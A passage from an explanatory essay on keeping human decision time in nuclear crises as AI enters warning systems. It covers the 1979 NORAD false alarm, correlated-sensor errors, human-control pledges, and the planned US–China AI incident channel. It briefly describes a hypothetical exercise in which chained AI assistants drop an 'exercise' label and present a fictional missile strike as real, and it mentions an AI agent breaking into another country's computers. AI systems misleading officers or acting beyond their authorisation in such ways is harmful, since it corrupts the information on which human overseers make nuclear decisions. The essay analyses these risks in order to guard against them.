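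Fast analysis could also give leaders more time. If software identifies a suspicious radar track in one minute instead of fifteen, they can use the other fourteen to call the opposing government. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that experience with AI may make people less likely to defer to it without checking, so some of the risks could shrink as people get used to the technology. But armed forces would gain much of that experience in peacetime, when software that treats every exercise as harmless would nearly always be right.

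## How can leaders keep enough time for nuclear and crisis decisions?

A country under nuclear attack might have half an hour before the first warheads land, and its leader gets only a small part of that. Sensors have to detect the launch, and officers have to assess whether the detection is real. Staff then have to bring the leader and senior advisers together on a call, which the military terms a conference. If the leader orders retaliation, the order has to reach the missile crews early enough for them to launch before the warheads destroy their silos. The time left for the decision is

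decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − conference − transmission

where transmission includes the launch itself.

The clearest public figures date from the Cold War. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents, gives warning times, the flight time left after a missile is detected. American satellites that detected the heat of a launch gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of land-based missiles, and an older radar network gave about 15. Another system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines off the North American coast. The sensors have changed, but a land-based missile still takes about as long to arrive.

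The next table combines these warning times with made-up figures for the other steps: 5 minutes for assessment, 5 for the conference and 12 for transmission, or 22 in total.

| Attack | Warning (minutes) | Left for the decision | Left if AI cuts assessment to 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, satellites working | 25–30 | 3–8 | 7–12 |
| Land-based missiles, radars only | About 15 | None (7 too few) | None (3 too few) |
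| Missiles from a nearby submarine | 3–7 | None (15–19 too few) | None (11–15 too few) |

The 3–8 minutes in the first row are close to the figure officials used at the time. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defence secretary, wrote that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In the other two rows, the president can't launch the silo-based missiles in time and has to rely on whatever survives the attack.

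### Where AI adds minutes and where it removes them

If faster assessment saved four minutes, it would roughly double the decision time in the first row. Staff could use the extra minutes to check whether the missiles' paths make sense or whether the data came from an exercise.

But losing the satellites would shorten the available time by 10 to 15 minutes. Faster assessment can't make up for that, because assessment takes only five minutes.

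The satellites that warn of a nuclear attack can also spot the shorter-range missiles that armies fire in conventional wars. An enemy with no thought of nuclear war might therefore blind them to get its conventional missiles past regional defences. The victim would then have to work out, with less warning than before, whether this was the first move of a nuclear attack.

Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's JADC2 strategy includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications with the joint network. This could give leaders better links and a fuller picture, but an opponent who attacks the network to stop air strikes could also damage the one that carries warnings to the president. Fast targeting makes this worse, because a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day can destroy several warning radars before their owner has decided whether the first loss was an accident.

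### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, the military assistant William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, was reporting that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski said he would wait for a second call to confirm the launch and the targets before he woke the president. When Odom called back, he said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

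That is Gates's account of what Brzezinski later told him, so some details may be exaggerated. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a computer test somehow got into the live warning display. The common explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, is inaccurate. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. The false attack appeared simultaneously on screens at two other headquarters, so three command centres were seeing the same piece of evidence.

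Accounts differ on how long the check took. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites an American diplomatic account in which built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight to conclude that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may measure different things. Either would fit within the 25 to 30 minutes of warning for land-based missiles, but an eight-minute check would have been too slow for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

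Accounts also disagree about how strongly American forces responded. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. The diplomatic account says that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status, but its writers had good reason to sound reassuring.

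Another false alarm came the following June, when a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in NORAD's routine messages, so that they reported 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no missiles, and commanders called off the alert. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts but to trust in "human safeguards". He was partly right, in that people stopped the alarms, but they could do so because the sensors didn't depend on the computer that had failed.

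The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more tense. Tension matters because it raises the chance that an alarm is real. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 200, the same alarm has about an 83% chance of being real.

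If a separate system that would miss only one real attack in 100 shows nothing, the 83% probability that the attack is real falls to less than 5%. But if the second system takes its data from the same faulty computer as the first, it will show the same attack, and the officers will be more confident even though they have no new evidence.

AI could create this false agreement in a new way. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The "exercise" label is lost along the way, so an officer sees three consistent reports of a strike that never happened. The article recommends using labels that survive copying and summarising, and testing the system by deliberately removing a label to see who notices.

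### Promises that a human will decide

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them.

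The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the 2024 accord as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The American statement at the time was much narrower and would allow AI to assess the warning, rank the responses and draft the order, as long as a person made the final choice. The 2022 pledge covers more, because assessing a warning is part of informing the decision, but one tired officer watching a screen could still count as human "involvement" in the assessment.

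Similarly, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The act gives little guidance on how the president should reach those decisions.

International texts on military AI cover more countries but are less binding. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. A year later it adopted another on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with the United States and Russia among those voting against. Both resolutions are only recommendations. The 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, part of a series of conferences on responsible military AI, produced a Blueprint for Action that includes human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it but China didn't, and neither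 joined the declaration from the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

Russia has joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 statement, which is a serious gap. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating if its leaders were dead or out of reach. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Perimeter as a precedent and doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise of human control. They think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

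### The US–China AI channel

The United States and China have also been trying to set up a direct line for AI emergencies. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi supported the idea when he met American leaders near San Francisco in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, however, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Interest revived in May 2026 after Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments.

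US and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two governments announced that they would establish a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

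The US and Chinese governments haven't publicly said what counts as an incident or who will answer the call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

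That last kind of call would need military officers at both ends, day and night. So far the dialogue's leaders are Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They may be good choices for discussing AI companies, but nobody should have to reach the treasury secretary to explain a radar failure. A channel that depends on trade talks could also stop being used during a tariff dispute.

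Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He also said that people should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would let SI make military decisions as long as people were involved, which is probably more than he meant to concede.

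No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments must still decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough.

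Russia did join a declaration the same day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and don't mention AI, but it could be a better place than the trade talks to discuss warning systems. UDN reported that the next round of the separate US–China AI dialogue would be held on 27 November.

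| Restraint | Whom it binds | What it covers | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 joint pledge | The US, Britain and France, politically | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | No |
| November 2024 statement | The US and China, politically | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | The US government, as a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Congress could ask for evidence; other countries couldn't |
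| UN resolutions | Nobody, legally | Military AI, including in nuclear command | No |
| REAIM blueprint | Endorsing states, politically | Responsible military AI, including nuclear use | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Unclear, since it is unwritten | "Major military actions" | No, because there is no text to check against |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments, once they settle the details | AI incidents, so far undefined | Partly; each side can see whether the other answers |
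| Shenzhen declaration | China, Russia and the US, politically | A dialogue on nuclear risks | Yes, as to whether talks happen |

Better drafting wouldn't fix most of the problems in the last column. An inspector could confirm that a person is at the launch console, but not how much software shaped that person's beliefs. Missile limits were easier to check, but even those lapsed when New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, governments could show each other how they test warning software, without handing over the software.

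### What a person needs besides the final say

Suppose a president has four minutes to decide. A screen shows an attack warning with 97% confidence and highlights one response, which the president approves. The government has kept the 2024 promise because a human made the decision, but the president had no time to ask where the 97% came from and no other information that could have contradicted it.

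Brzezinski wasn't in a much better position to judge the warning in 1979 until Odom's third call gave him information from sensors that the fault hadn't affected. If engineers had combined data from those sensors and the faulty computer into a single confidence score, Odom might have had nothing different to report.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that military AI needs clear limits on which decisions must stay human. Governments also need rules about the conditions in which people make those decisions. One rule might require two sensors with no shared software to agree before anyone presents an attack as confirmed. Another might let a duty officer report a disagreement directly to the president's conference, so that a program doesn't average it out. Governments could test these rules by feeding a false attack into their own exercises and seeing whether anyone catches it.

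### Hotlines, separate sensors and pauses

A hotline call can't settle whether an attack is real, because a real attacker would also deny it. If a leader has three to eight minutes to decide, and connecting and translating the call takes five, the call uses up most or all of that time.

Hotlines are more useful for explaining one's own behaviour. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, waited until American newspapers had reported it, then complained to Carter through his ambassador that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting. The Americans had found the error within minutes, but they took well over a week to finish discussing it. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) shows that on 21 November Odom was still arranging for Carter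 to see Brown's longer explanation, "if only for the record".

Washington might have called Moscow immediately to say that a computer fault had sent up ten fighters, and that Soviet radar operators could soon see them turn back. Such a claim is more useful than a denial because the other side can check it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it. Frequent test calls would be an easy way to begin, since a duty officer is more likely to trust a line that has worked recently.

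Separating nuclear warning from conventional command would help with the problems in the time budget. At least one route from the sensors to the president should share no software or network with the systems that choose conventional targets. This would cost money, and officers would lose some of the benefit of seeing everything in one place. As a compromise, nuclear warning data could flow out to the joint network but nothing could flow back. Governments could also tell rivals which satellites and radars serve nuclear warning, so that rivals can avoid attacking them. A rival may suspect that the list protects equipment with a conventional use, and it will sometimes be right, so a promise not to attack these systems would have to be mutual.

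Rivals can agree on pauses early in a crisis, although they can't pause a missile already in flight. They might promise that if either side hits a nuclear warning site, both will stop striking military command targets for 12 hours while they talk. Like any pause, this has military drawbacks, but it is easier to verify than a promise about software because each side can see whether the strikes have stopped.

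Leaders would gain the most time if they did not have to launch before the warheads land. If a president is confident that submarines and their communications will survive, the 22 minutes taken up by other steps no longer limit the time to decide, and the decision can wait for hours. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair saw the opposite happen in the late 1970s, when American planners adopted an option to launch under attack, which he thought weakened the requirement to confirm that an attack was real. The Soviet Perimeter system may also have reduced the pressure on leaders to launch quickly, but only by leaving the last decision to a few people in a bunker and a set of automatic conditions.

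If a president waits rather than firing on warning, the country might lose most of its land-based missiles, and the president may not trust communications to survive the attack. Some campaigners would go further and take those missiles off high alert, but putting them back on alert during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. A president can avoid that problem by keeping the missiles on alert and dropping the plan to fire them on warning alone. Other governments couldn't verify the change, but the president would have the extra time whether or not they believed it.
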